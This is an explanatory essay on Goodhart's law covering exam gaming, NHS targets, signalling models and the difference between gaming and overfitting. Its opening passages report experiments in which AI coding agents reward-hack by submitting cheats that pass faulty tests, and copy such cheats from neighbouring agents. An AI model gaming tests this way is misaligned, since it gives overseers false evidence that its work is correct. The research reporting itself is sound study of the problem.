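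Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Copying may not explain all of this, since some agents in a separate experiment cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

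These results show that seeing an example of gaming can cause more of it, which the car inspections could not establish. The percentages are much less likely to carry over to other settings. In these experiments honest work could never pass every test, whereas a pupil can do well in an exam by learning mathematics. Agents also have no career to lose. Even among AI models the results differ widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

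### What limits the spread

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also worked out when a few cheats will multiply. Suppose 2 percent of the accepted programs are cheats and each new agent sees five of them. About 10 percent of agents then see a cheat. If one in twenty of those copies it, 0.5 percent of all agents cheat. What happens next depends on how often honest work succeeds. If half of honest attempts pass, cheats make up only about 1 percent of the next set of accepted programs, so they are dying out. If only a tenth pass, the share rises to about 5 percent. In general, cheating grows from a small start if

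(examples seen × chance of copying one cheat) / honest success rate

is greater than 1. In their experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats over time, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several groups and grew in some. Gaming should therefore spread more easily when a target is nearly impossible to meet honestly.

Rising costs limit gaming. Fay and Gil would stop gaming if it cost more than 0.5, and the cost may rise as gaming spreads, for example if more applicants want the same few coaches. The number of people who game is limited even if the cost stays constant. Suppose ten equal applicants compete for one place and gaming costs 0.2. If four of them game, each has a one in four chance, worth 0.25. A fifth would reduce the chance for each person gaming to 0.2, and would gain nothing after paying the cost. Gaming therefore stops at four or five people, and the other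 applicants have no chance.

Detection works well against people who weigh the likely gains and losses. Gaming is worth an extra 0.3 of a university place to Fay, so if she has a one in ten chance of being caught, a penalty worth more than three places will deter her. The same penalty may fail against selection. In a simpler version of their model, Smaldino and McElreath found that frequent repeat studies could make careful laboratories better off on average. But the highest totals still belonged to careless laboratories that nobody had caught, and those are the ones others copy. Checking methods directly may do more. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), simulated funders reduced false discoveries by drawing lots among laboratories that met a standard of rigour.

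Norms against gaming can slow all three processes. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds people who care about the goal to a model of selection and finds that their commitment can stop methods from drifting entirely towards the measure. Competition still pushes these people further towards the measure than they would like.

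Among Vaid's agents, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating most when it came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In a separate experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 percent if the record already marked it as accepted.

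## When a target remains a good measure

Some measures stay accurate after they become targets, and at least one exam predicted pupils' futures better after universities began to select by it. Strathern's wording, in which a measure that becomes a target "ceases" to be a good measure, is therefore too broad. How accurate a measure is once it becomes a target depends on what it counts, who records it and what people have to do to raise it.

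### Thermostats and smallpox

Dan Davies argues against Strathern's sentence in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, yet its reading remains a good measure of it. In a campaign to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is both the target and a very good sign of whether the campaign is working. Davies concludes that Goodhart's law concerns proxies, numbers that stand in for something people cannot observe directly. M3 was a proxy because the Bank of England watched it as a possible sign of what was happening to incomes and prices.

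Central banks have since largely given up such intermediate targets and aim at inflation itself. Davies points out in a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. Davies also thinks that people who complain about "teaching to the test" should complain about the test. There would be nothing wrong with teaching to an exam that covered everything pupils ought to learn.

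The thermostat also benefits from measuring air, which gains nothing from a particular reading. Measures are less reliable when people sometimes gain from the result. For example, a tenant who wants more heat than the landlord allows can put a cold cloth over the sensor, making the reading a poor guide to the room's temperature.

The smallpox count has the same weakness. A reader who replied to the later post argued that people can count only the smallpox cases that somebody has detected or reported. Suppose a district has 100 cases and its clinics normally find 80. If an official halves testing to improve the figure, the clinics may find only 40, although just as many people are ill. The official could also change how the district compiles its figures, or let clinics know that bad news is unwelcome. The same reader saw obvious problems in letting a central bank compile the inflation figures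 it is accountable for.

Davies accepts that outputs can be hard to measure accurately, but he treats this as a separate problem from Goodhart's law. That is a fair reading of Goodhart's original wording, since a false count is not a statistical regularity that has broken down. The distinction matters less to anyone who relies on the count, because the figure has become misleading as a result of somebody having a reason to change it. A direct count is therefore a safe target only if the people who gain from a good figure can't control how it is recorded or defined.

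Davies's advice to target the thing you care about is also often impossible to follow. Another reader replied that no test can capture everything people want from education, especially across a whole country. Whether a proxy remains a good measure once it becomes a target depends on who can raise it easily, what kind of effort raises it, and what people neglect while raising it.

### When the better candidates pay less

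In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied how employers can learn about workers from a qualification even if it adds nothing to their work. By the definitions used here, all the effort to get such a qualification is gaming. The qualification still separates good workers from ordinary ones if good workers find it easier to get.

For example, a good worker is worth 2 to an employer and an ordinary worker is worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. It pays 2 to anyone who has finished a certain course and 1 to everyone else, so finishing the course raises a worker's pay by 1. Each year of the course costs a good worker 0.5 in effort and fees, and an ordinary worker 1.

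| Length of course | Cost to a good worker | Cost to an ordinary worker | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | 0.40 | 0.80 | Everybody |
| 1.5 years | 0.75 | 1.50 | Good workers only |
| 2.5 years | 1.25 | 2.50 | Nobody |

Any course length between one and two years separates the two groups. The employer then pays everybody what they are worth, but good workers spend much of their extra pay on a course that teaches them nothing. If a year cost both groups 0.5, no length would separate them, because everybody would make the same choice.

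Even when ordinary workers must give up more than good workers to meet a standard, it separates the two groups only if it is set at the right level for the reward. Suppose good workers become worth 3, and the extra pay for finishing the course rises from 1 to 2. Ordinary workers now take the 1.5-year course too, since they gain 2 and give up 1.5, so the qualification is no longer informative even though the course hasn't changed. A three-year course would separate the groups again, but good workers would have to give up twice as much as before. A larger reward can therefore make a fixed standard uninformative, as Strathern's sentence suggests, but raising the standard can restore the information.

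An exam meets Spence's condition if the pupils who know most also find it easiest to gain extra marks. The condition fails here because Chloe can gain marks far more easily than Dev and Ella, who know more mathematics than she does.

### Which kind of effort pays

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, the teacher chooses how much the test and the homework each count, and that choice can determine whether students study or cheat.

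In this invented example, an hour of studying adds 3 marks to the test and 3 to the homework. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 4 marks to the test, and an hour of looking up answers online adds 5 to the homework. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the student's final grade.

| Test / homework weight | Study | Cheat on the test | Look up homework answers |
|---|---|---|---|
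| 100% / 0% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0% / 100% | 3 | 0 | 5 |

A student who wants the best grade cheats if only one of two scores counts and studies if both count equally. Studying is the best choice whenever the test has between 40 and 75 percent of the weight. Within that range, grades rise because students learn more, although they are no more honest than before.

Sometimes the teacher has no good rule to choose. To match an hour of studying on both scores, this student would need 45 minutes of cheating on the test and 36 minutes of looking up answers, or 81 minutes in all, so studying is quicker. But if each form of cheating added 7 marks an hour, matching it would take only about 51 minutes, and cheating would raise the grade faster than studying whatever the weights were.

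Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the right test in general for rules that never give a worse outcome for better scores. If people can do better on the measures by swapping the effort a designer wants for other effort, no such rule will get them to make the wanted effort. If they can't, a weighted sum of the measures will get them to make it.

The same reasoning applies to a website that ranks restaurants by reviews and number of visitors. An owner can pay for favourable reviews or pay people to check in, but has to do both to match the effect of better food, which improves reviews and attracts more visitors.

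The designer needs to know how productive each kind of effort is, and the model assumes that people work out their best response correctly. Students also differ. One whose older sister kept last year's answers may gain 7 marks an hour from cheating, even under weights that lead everyone else to study.

### Work that nobody measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Rewarding a measured task draws effort away from unmeasured ones that compete with it for the worker's time or attention.

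Suppose a teacher has four free hours a week to divide between arithmetic practice and science experiments. The first hour on either is worth 4 to her pupils, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. She cares about her pupils, so she spends two hours on each, for a total value of 14. The school then starts rewarding arithmetic scores, which makes each hour of practice worth an extra 2.5 to her.

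| Bonus per hour of arithmetic | Hours of arithmetic | Hours of experiments | Total value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

With the bonus of 2.5, a third hour of arithmetic brings her 4.5, more than the 3 from a second hour of experiments. The scores rise, and they correctly show that pupils know more arithmetic. But anyone who uses them to judge the teaching overall will think it has improved when it has got worse.

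The loss depends on the two tasks competing for the teacher's time. If she had hours to spare, she could add arithmetic without giving up experiments, and if arithmetic practice made the experiments go faster, the bonus might help both. The Chicago teachers who cut back on science and social studies do not seem to have had spare time.

Using more indicators may not solve the problem. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) conclude from the 1991 model that neither a few good indicators nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion if they omit important parts of the work.

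### A Brazilian exam before and after

It is hard to test whether higher stakes make an exam less informative, because the people who take it usually change too. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) found a case in Brazil where the stakes rose while the exam and the pupils stayed much the same.

The exam, called the ENEM, began in 1998 to inform the public about how secondary schools were performing. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned it so that universities could also use it for admissions. The new version had an essay and 180 questions in four subjects.

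Brazil's federal universities charge no tuition and are among the most selective in the country. Each used to set its own entrance exam. Some switched to the ENEM in 2009, and others waited five years or more. About four fifths of their students come from the state where the university is, so in the same year the ENEM could matter much more to pupils in one state than in another.

Reyes and colleagues used records for 2.5 million final-year pupils from 2009 to 2017. They chose 3,276 schools where many pupils took the ENEM anyway, because the government used it to report on schools. They compared how scores changed in states whose universities had switched with how they changed over the same years in states whose universities had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that scores in the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without the switch. Neither the number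 of pupils taking the exam nor their family background changed noticeably with the switch, which makes the assumption more believable.

The estimates describe a change from none to all of the federal places depending on the ENEM. Before the switch, pupils at private schools, who mostly come from richer families, were 1.23 standard deviations ahead of pupils at public schools. The switch widened this gap by 0.11, or about 9 percent. Private pupils' scores rose by roughly 0.10, while public pupils' scores did not change measurably. The gap between pupils from higher-income and lower-income families grew by 0.09.

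This was enough to affect where people could study. A private-school pupil who would just have qualified for a middle-ranking federal programme in their state could now get into one ranked above 58 percent of the others. Preparation seems to have played a part, because the gap with public schools grew by 0.18 for private schools that used a test-preparation company's curriculum.

The researchers also linked the scores of about 1.3 million of these pupils to later records and measured how strongly the scores correlated with what happened to the pupils afterwards.

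| Outcome | Correlation before | Change after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any college by 2019 | 0.37 | +0.04 |
| Earned a degree by 2019 | 0.26 | +0.03 |
| Stayed in college for three years* | 0.14 | +0.03 |
| Finished the programme within five years* | 0.07 | +0.04 |

*Among pupils who enrolled.*

Higher stakes made the scores better predictors of all four outcomes. The correlations also rose among students in the same programme, where the correlation with staying three years rose by 0.04. The improvement therefore probably didn't come only from high scorers getting into better programmes and doing well because of them.

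The improvement is real but small. The score's informativeness about whether pupils stayed in college for three years, measured by the square of the correlation, rose from about 2 percent to about 3 percent. The results for wages are inconclusive. The score's correlation with hourly pay rose, but its correlation with the logarithm of hourly pay, which gives less influence to very high earners, fell. Only about a quarter of the pupils appeared in the wage records, and many of the others were still studying.

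### How the gap and the accuracy can both grow

The gap compares the average scores of two groups, while informativeness depends on how well each person's score predicts what they go on to do. In the invented example of four pupils below, public pupils' scores stay the same, as they roughly did in Brazil.

| Pupil | School | Later university mark | Score, low stakes | Score, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
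| Hugo | Private | 80 | 62 | 74 |
| Ines | Private | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Joana | Public | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Kaio | Public | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| *Gap between schools* | | *20* | *7* | *13* |
| *Informativeness* | | | *0.50* | *0.75* |

Hugo saw no reason to prepare while the exam decided nothing. Once a university place depended on it, he worked hard, as he will at university. His 12 extra points nearly double the gap between the schools, but they also show a difference between him and Ines that was missing from the earlier scores. Joana will do as well as Ines at university and is still seven points behind her, so a more accurate exam can remain unfair to particular pupils.

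In Brazil, family background explains part of the improvement in how well exam scores predict college outcomes, since money helps pupils prepare for an exam and stay at university. When Reyes and colleagues allowed for private schooling, family income, parents' education and race, the improvement shrank by 37 percent for staying three years and by 60 percent for finishing within five. When they also compared only pupils from the same school, it shrank by more than 80 percent for both outcomes. The scores had mostly become better at predicting which schools' pupils would persist, and only slightly better at predicting which classmates would. Comparing classmates made no further difference for enrolling in college or earning a degree.

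Preparation also seems to have covered useful material. Private pupils' lead in correct answers grew in all seven areas of mathematics and in 29 of 30 narrower skills. Across subjects, the lead tended to grow most on the skills that best predicted whether a student would stay in college. This pattern would be unlikely if pupils had only learned tricks for particular questions. The government wanted the new exam to fit more closely than many of the old entrance exams with what schools and universities teach, which may have made studying the most productive way to prepare.

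The findings come from Brazil, where pupils already competed hard for university places. Before the switch, applicants to a federal university had to prepare for its own exam, so the change mostly affected which exam they prepared for. The findings therefore offer little guidance on what would happen if a country introduced competitive exams for the first time. The earlier ENEM may also have been a poor measure because some pupils didn't try, like the American pupils who scored higher when Gneezy and colleagues offered them money. The data don't measure effort, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from pupils taking the exam seriously.

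Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence against the claim that a measure "ceases" to be good when it becomes a target. The ENEM predicted success at university better after it became a target than it had before.

### Ambulances that arrive in eight minutes

Targets in the English National Health Service (NHS) produced both large reported improvements and well-documented gaming. From 2001 the government published star ratings for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services. Each rating summarised about 50 targets and indicators, and managers of trusts with poor results risked losing their jobs.

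Bevan and Hood compare England with the rest of the United Kingdom, which did not publish such ratings. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The comparison suggests that the targets worked, but it relies on reported figures, and the four health services differed in other ways.

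Ambulance response times are close to the kind of target Davies recommends, because someone whose heart has stopped needs help quickly. Since 1996 ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent in 2002–03.

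An official inspection then found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls unevenly but gradually with each minute. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight.

Trusts also classified calls differently, with some counting fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50 percent. The rules did not make clear when timing should start. The smallpox count could be distorted in the same two ways, by false entries and by a convenient definition.

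One hospital met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, according to the hospital's incident records, and the true number was probably higher. Like the teacher who gave up experiments for arithmetic, the hospital sacrificed unmeasured work to improve its measured results.

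Nobody had audited the figures systematically, so the evidence of gaming comes from separate inspections, spot checks and surveys. Depending on the source, between 7 and 33 percent of the organisations examined had gamed a target. These percentages don't show how many records each organisation altered. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

### The four-hour target in emergency departments

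Another target required hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients were within the limit, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they were, though some may have misjudged the time. The survey figure had still risen from 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests that waits really were getting shorter.

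Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals gamed the target. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance.

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for both gaming and effort substitution, where hospitals neglect work that nobody measures. In data from all 155 English hospital trusts, waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and the researchers found no evidence of the harms critics had predicted. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports similar findings from 15 emergency departments over the same years, with no change in deaths in the department, admissions or return visits within a week.

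The two accounts are compatible. Bevan and Hood collected cases in which something had gone wrong, while Kelman and Friedman looked for effects across the whole country. A few hospitals could keep ambulances waiting without much effect on national figures. The national study could also detect only harm that showed up in the data hospitals recorded. Every English hospital had the same target, so neither side could compare hospitals that had it with similar ones that did not.

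Hospitals may also have met the target by making lasting changes. *Effort as Investment* (Friedman and Kelman, 2007), an earlier paper on temporary rewards for British hospitals, found that performance improved before and after the rewarded periods as well as during them. It found little sign that hospitals neglected unrewarded aspects of care. Reorganising how a hospital receives patients, unlike borrowing staff for a week, brings a benefit that continues after the reward ends.

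Bevan himself later defended the policy in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009), where he argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. James Gubb, who took the other side in the same journal, thought they had worsened problems of leadership, communication and teamwork that no target could fix.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), which covers visits to emergency departments between 2011 and 2013, when hospitals could already be fined for missing the target. A visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the last ten minutes before the limit as in any other ten-minute period, according to NBER's summary of the research, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018).

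A spike at a limit was a sign of false records in Colombia and in the ambulance services, but in the emergency departments the researchers concluded that staff had actually sped up. They used the shape of the distribution away from the limit to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. Patients whose waits the target affected left the department 19 minutes sooner, and their death rate over the next 30 days was 14 percent lower.

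Hospitals also changed some admission decisions to meet the target. Affected patients were 12 percent more likely to be admitted to a ward, and the extra admissions involved so little treatment that many probably served only to end the recorded wait. The researchers credit the fall in deaths to shorter waits, because it was larger in groups whose waits fell more and did not vary with the rise in admissions.

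These estimates assume that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise similar to those they did not hurry. The groups looked alike in the recorded data, but doctors may have noticed differences that nobody wrote down. The method also leaves out longer-term effects of the target, such as new computer systems for tracking patients.

The spike therefore reflects both improvement and gaming. An accurate record of a patient leaving the emergency department after 3 hours and 55 minutes may mean that they received treatment sooner because of the target, or that a doctor sent them to a ward to avoid a fine.

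## How it differs from overfitting and other failures of proxies

Most of the measures described so far that went wrong did so because people changed their behaviour once a reward or penalty depended on the number. A measure can also mislead when nobody reacts to it. Exam marks include some luck, so a university that admits the highest scorers will admit some pupils who were only lucky. People often use the name Goodhart's law for failures of this kind too, and for *overfitting*, which means fitting a model to accidents of a limited sample, so that it predicts new cases from the same population badly.

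### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking the goal.

In the *regressional* mechanism, selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose pupils' learning has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and luck moves each mark up or down with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow bell curves, pupils who score 80 have an average learning of 76 and would average about 76 on a similar exam the following week. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four mechanisms because it arises with any measure that isn't exact.

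In the *extremal* mechanism, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. A wind gauge may be accurate up to a certain speed and read too low beyond it. An engineer who has learned from ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading will underestimate the damage in a storm. The same can happen with a perfect gauge if damage rises increasingly steeply with wind speed and the engineer has fitted a straight line to data from calmer weather.

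The *causal* mechanism starts with an action by the designer. Pupils with many books at home tend to do well at school, so suppose a government posts 200 books to every family. Every home now has more books, but pupils learn nothing from books that stay in the box, and the number of books becomes a worse guide to which families read. This government mistook a correlation for a cause, but designers can run into the problem without making that mistake. A company that builds many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind there, however well it understands the weather. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the version that involves ignorance, and finds that learning from data without regard to their causal structure can separate the measure from the goal.

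The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party with different aims. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The bounty created the motive, as university places do in the exam game. In other cases the motive exists before the measure. Spammers already want to reach readers before anyone installs a filter, and once there is one, they write messages that it will let through.

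| Mechanism | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Needs a responder? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | No |
| Extremal | The relationship is different at extreme values | No |
| Causal | The designer's own action changes the relationship | No |
| Adversarial | Somebody else acts on the measure for their own ends | Yes |

The mechanisms often occur together, and a responder can use any of the other three. When Chloe raises her mark without learning any mathematics, she changes the measure without changing what it is meant to indicate, as the government did with the number of books.

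### What can go wrong without a responder

The harm that selection can do by itself depends largely on how big a measure's errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and work out what happens to G among the cases with the highest M as selection becomes stricter.

In an invented example, 10,000 pupils sit an exam, and their learning is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each pupil's mark equals their learning, except that a faulty machine adds 500 to the mark of each of ten randomly chosen pupils. A university assumes the marks are accurate and admits pupils from the highest mark down.

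| Pupils admitted | Their average learning |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 95 |
| 100 | 95 |
| 20 | 75 |
| 10 | 50 |

Being more selective helps at first, but the ten pupils with false marks are always admitted, so they make up a larger share of the group as it shrinks. If the university admits only ten pupils, it gets those ten, who know no more than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several shapes of error. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a very high score remains good evidence of a high goal. The correlation between measure and goal within the selected group falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Other errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors, though uncommon, occur far more often than under a bell curve. With such errors, if the goal has an upper limit, as learning does in the example, stricter selection first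 raises the average goal and then lowers it, until the designer might as well have chosen at random. If the goal has a heavy tail too, as wealth does, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

They use these results to suggest a limit on how selective a designer should be. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, choosing fewer than the top 14 percent could be counterproductive, and safely choosing the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. But these figures depend on the kind of error. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.88, so by the same formula the university shouldn't admit fewer than about 55 percent. Yet it does much better by admitting 10 percent than by admitting half. Marks and learning are negatively correlated among the 1,000 pupils it admits, because the ten highest marks belong to ordinary pupils. The university was still right to select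 that group, even though it can't trust the ranking within it.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) accounts for this by also tracking the average goal. It calls the outcome benign if the correlation fades but the goal keeps rising to its maximum, weak if the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and strong if the goal sinks to its minimum.

They also drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal, again without introducing an adversary. Suppose the exam office records absent pupils as 999, and the pupils who stay away are mostly those who know least. Absentees then fill the top of the list, and a very selective university admits some of the weakest pupils in the country. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a mathematical example where the largest errors also tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and show that the average goal falls towards its minimum.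 It falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter, so a heavier tail isn't always worse. For bell curves, the result stays benign even if error and goal are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

A measure with no error can also fail if it covers only part of the goal. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example where the value of a situation is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. At the start there are 3 units of each. Somebody who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total value falls from 6 to about 4.25, even though happiness was measured correctly throughout.

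Beauty falls to zero because any resources used for it could produce more happiness instead. Neth takes the general result from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If every feature uses up resources, maximising a measure that counts only some features reduces all the others to their lowest possible level.

The same policy does not always make things worse overall. Starting from 2 units of each, it raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore looks for conditions under which it does harm. One, called Actual Balance, holds if some uncounted feature is above its minimum now and every possible situation with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Starting from 3 units of each meets this condition, because no situation without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but starting from 2 units of each does not. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the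 best possible situations all include more than the minimum of some uncounted feature. Maximising the measure then misses the best outcome, here about 3.32 units of each, but may still improve on the present.

The teacher who gave up science experiments for arithmetic was responding to a bonus. A head teacher who controls the timetable and looks only at arithmetic scores could make the same mistake without offering anyone a reward. Neth's theorem describes only the end result of maximisation, not how soon the harm begins or whether things improve first. A designer who optimises a partial measure only slightly may therefore benefit from it.

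### Why gaming is not overfitting

Overfitting can also happen without anyone responding to the measure. Suppose the lender from the earlier example fits its line to only a few past borrowers. The true slope is 0.5, but a few people with high scores happened to repay unusually well, so the lender estimates 0.7. Its predictions would be poor even for people who had never heard of the lender. Hennessy and Goodhart describe an overfitted model as one whose estimates vary too much from sample to sample.

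The case for treating gaming as a different problem has four steps.

1. Overfitting is an error about a population that stays the same.
2. When people respond to a rule, the rule changes the population it applies to.
3. More data from the old population reduce an error about that population, but they can't undo a change in it.
4. The two errors therefore need different checks and different cures.

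By definition, an overfitted line fails on new borrowers who are just like the old ones, so the error appears even if the borrowers don't change.

The premise about a changing population is empirical. With a slope of 0.5 and a gaming ability of 1, a borrower whose natural level is 4 now has a score of 4.5. In the old data, people with a score of 4.5 were a little more reliable than this borrower. The borrower is as likely to repay as before, but the score no longer means what it did. If borrowers ignored the rule or couldn't change their scores, the premise would be false and the old line would still work.

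A rule can also change a population without anyone responding to it. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless methods spread among honest laboratories, although none of them acted strategically. Anyone who used data on the earlier laboratories to judge the later ones would misjudge them. This is not overfitting, because a larger sample of the earlier laboratories would not help.

The table gives a numerical example of the third step. In it, the scores and the part of repayment that they don't explain each have a standard deviation of 1, and every new borrower has a gaming ability of 1.

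| Old borrowers in the data | Typical error in the slope | Average Goodhart bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The error in the slope almost disappears as the sample grows, while the bias settles at 0.25. The bias is slightly larger in the small sample because it depends on the square of the slope, and chance errors in the slope raise that square on average. Overfitting therefore makes a lender's gaming problem a little worse.

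Hennessy and Goodhart separate overfitting from Goodhart's law in a formula for the average squared error. One term is the error the model would make with honest data. Another is the square of the Goodhart bias, here 0.25² = 0.0625. A further term combines these and is zero if the honest predictions are right on average. A lender with unlimited old data could remove the error due to sampling, but the 0.0625 would remain.

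The standard check for overfitting also misses gaming. Statisticians fit the model to part of their data and test its predictions on the rest. A lender's model based on a million past borrowers would pass this check easily, because none of those borrowers had a reason to change their scores. Once the lender announced the rule, every prediction would be 0.25 too high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also object that testing an algorithm on fixed data can't show how it will change the people who use it. They simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The test underestimated this drift. The version with the best test score reached a true value of 986, although another version would have reached 56,539. The simulated user isn't trying to influence the system, so this is another example of a population changing without gaming.

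More data can help if they are collected after the announcement. If everybody games equally, the lender can estimate the 0.25 from the new data and subtract it. If some people game far more than others, the scores usually carry less information, and data on a million new borrowers would only let the lender measure that loss of information more precisely.

### Telling the two apart

A designer whose predictions have gone wrong may not know whether the cause is gaming, overfitting or something else, such as a recession that has changed how borrowers with a given score behave. The table lists what the designer could check and what they would expect to find under each cause.

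| Check | Overfitting | Response to the rule | Outside change, such as a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict old cases that were set aside | Poor predictions | Good predictions | Good predictions |
| Fit the model to many more old cases | Error shrinks | Error remains | Error remains |
| Predict new people who gain nothing from their score | Poor predictions | Good predictions | Poor predictions |
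| Raise the reward but keep the formula | No change | Error grows | No change |
| See whom the errors favour | Nobody in particular | Mostly the people judged | Depends on the change |

The most useful check is the one on people with nothing to gain, because only a response to the rule makes predictions good for them and poor for everyone else. Camacho and Conover did something similar in Colombia with household surveys that carried no benefits, and researchers who compare high-stakes exams with low-stakes ones use the same idea. The check works less well if people stop trying when nothing depends on the result, as some GRE volunteers probably did.

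The checks can also give mixed results, since a designer may have several problems at once. Suppose that in a small sample, borrowers who applied on a Tuesday happened to repay more often, so the lender gives extra points for Tuesday applications. This is overfitting, because the day has nothing to do with repayment. Once borrowers find out, they all apply on Tuesdays, which is gaming. Overfitted rules are attractive to game because they can reward things that take almost no effort to change.

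Gaming and overfitting are easier to confuse because they share at least one remedy, smaller weights. Statisticians often limit the weights in a model because smaller weights vary less from one sample to the next. Smaller weights also give people less reason to game, and Hennessy and Goodhart conclude that tighter limits reduce both problems. Frankel and Kartik also recommend a smaller weight, but they say their argument is "orthogonal to concerns about model overfitting". Their designer, who isn't working from a small sample, wants a smaller weight only because people would then manipulate their scores less.

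Averaging several models can also help with both overfitting and gaming, but for different reasons. It reduces overfitting because the chance errors of different models partly cancel out. Hennessy and Goodhart show that it can also reduce the cost of gaming. Suppose one model has a slope of 0.5 on a borrower's income and another has a slope of 0.5 on their savings. With either model alone, a borrower with a gaming ability of 1 incurs a gaming cost of 0.125. The average of the two models has a slope of 0.25 on each, so gaming both costs a total of 0.0625. The cost halves because it depends on the square of each slope, not on sampling errors.

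### The case for calling overfitting Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of the law, and their argument is reasonable. A statistician choosing a model wants accuracy on all future cases but measures accuracy on a sample. Among models picked at random, the two are correlated. But if the statistician searches a vast number of models for the one with the highest accuracy on the sample, part of that model's score is due to luck. Accuracy on the sample has become a target and stopped being a good measure, as Strathern's sentence says.

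Of the four mechanisms, this is the regressional one. The candidates here are models, and scoring them doesn't change them. The statistician only picks among them, whereas in the exam game the pupils change their behaviour once their marks count.

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein based a "strong version" of Goodhart's law on overfitting. In this version, pursuing a measure effectively enough makes the goal worse, whereas in the ordinary version the goal only stops improving. He fitted models of different sizes to the same ten data points. A model with 4 adjustable numbers could not pass through every point but followed the general trend. A model with 10 passed through every point but was far from the trend elsewhere. He argued that schools, governments and markets can fail in the same way when they become too efficient at pursuing a proxy.

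The strong version holds in some cases but not in general. Stricter selection eventually lowers the goal in some of the heavy-tailed cases above, but keeps raising it when errors follow a bell curve. In Neth's example, maximising happiness does harm from one starting point and a little good from another.

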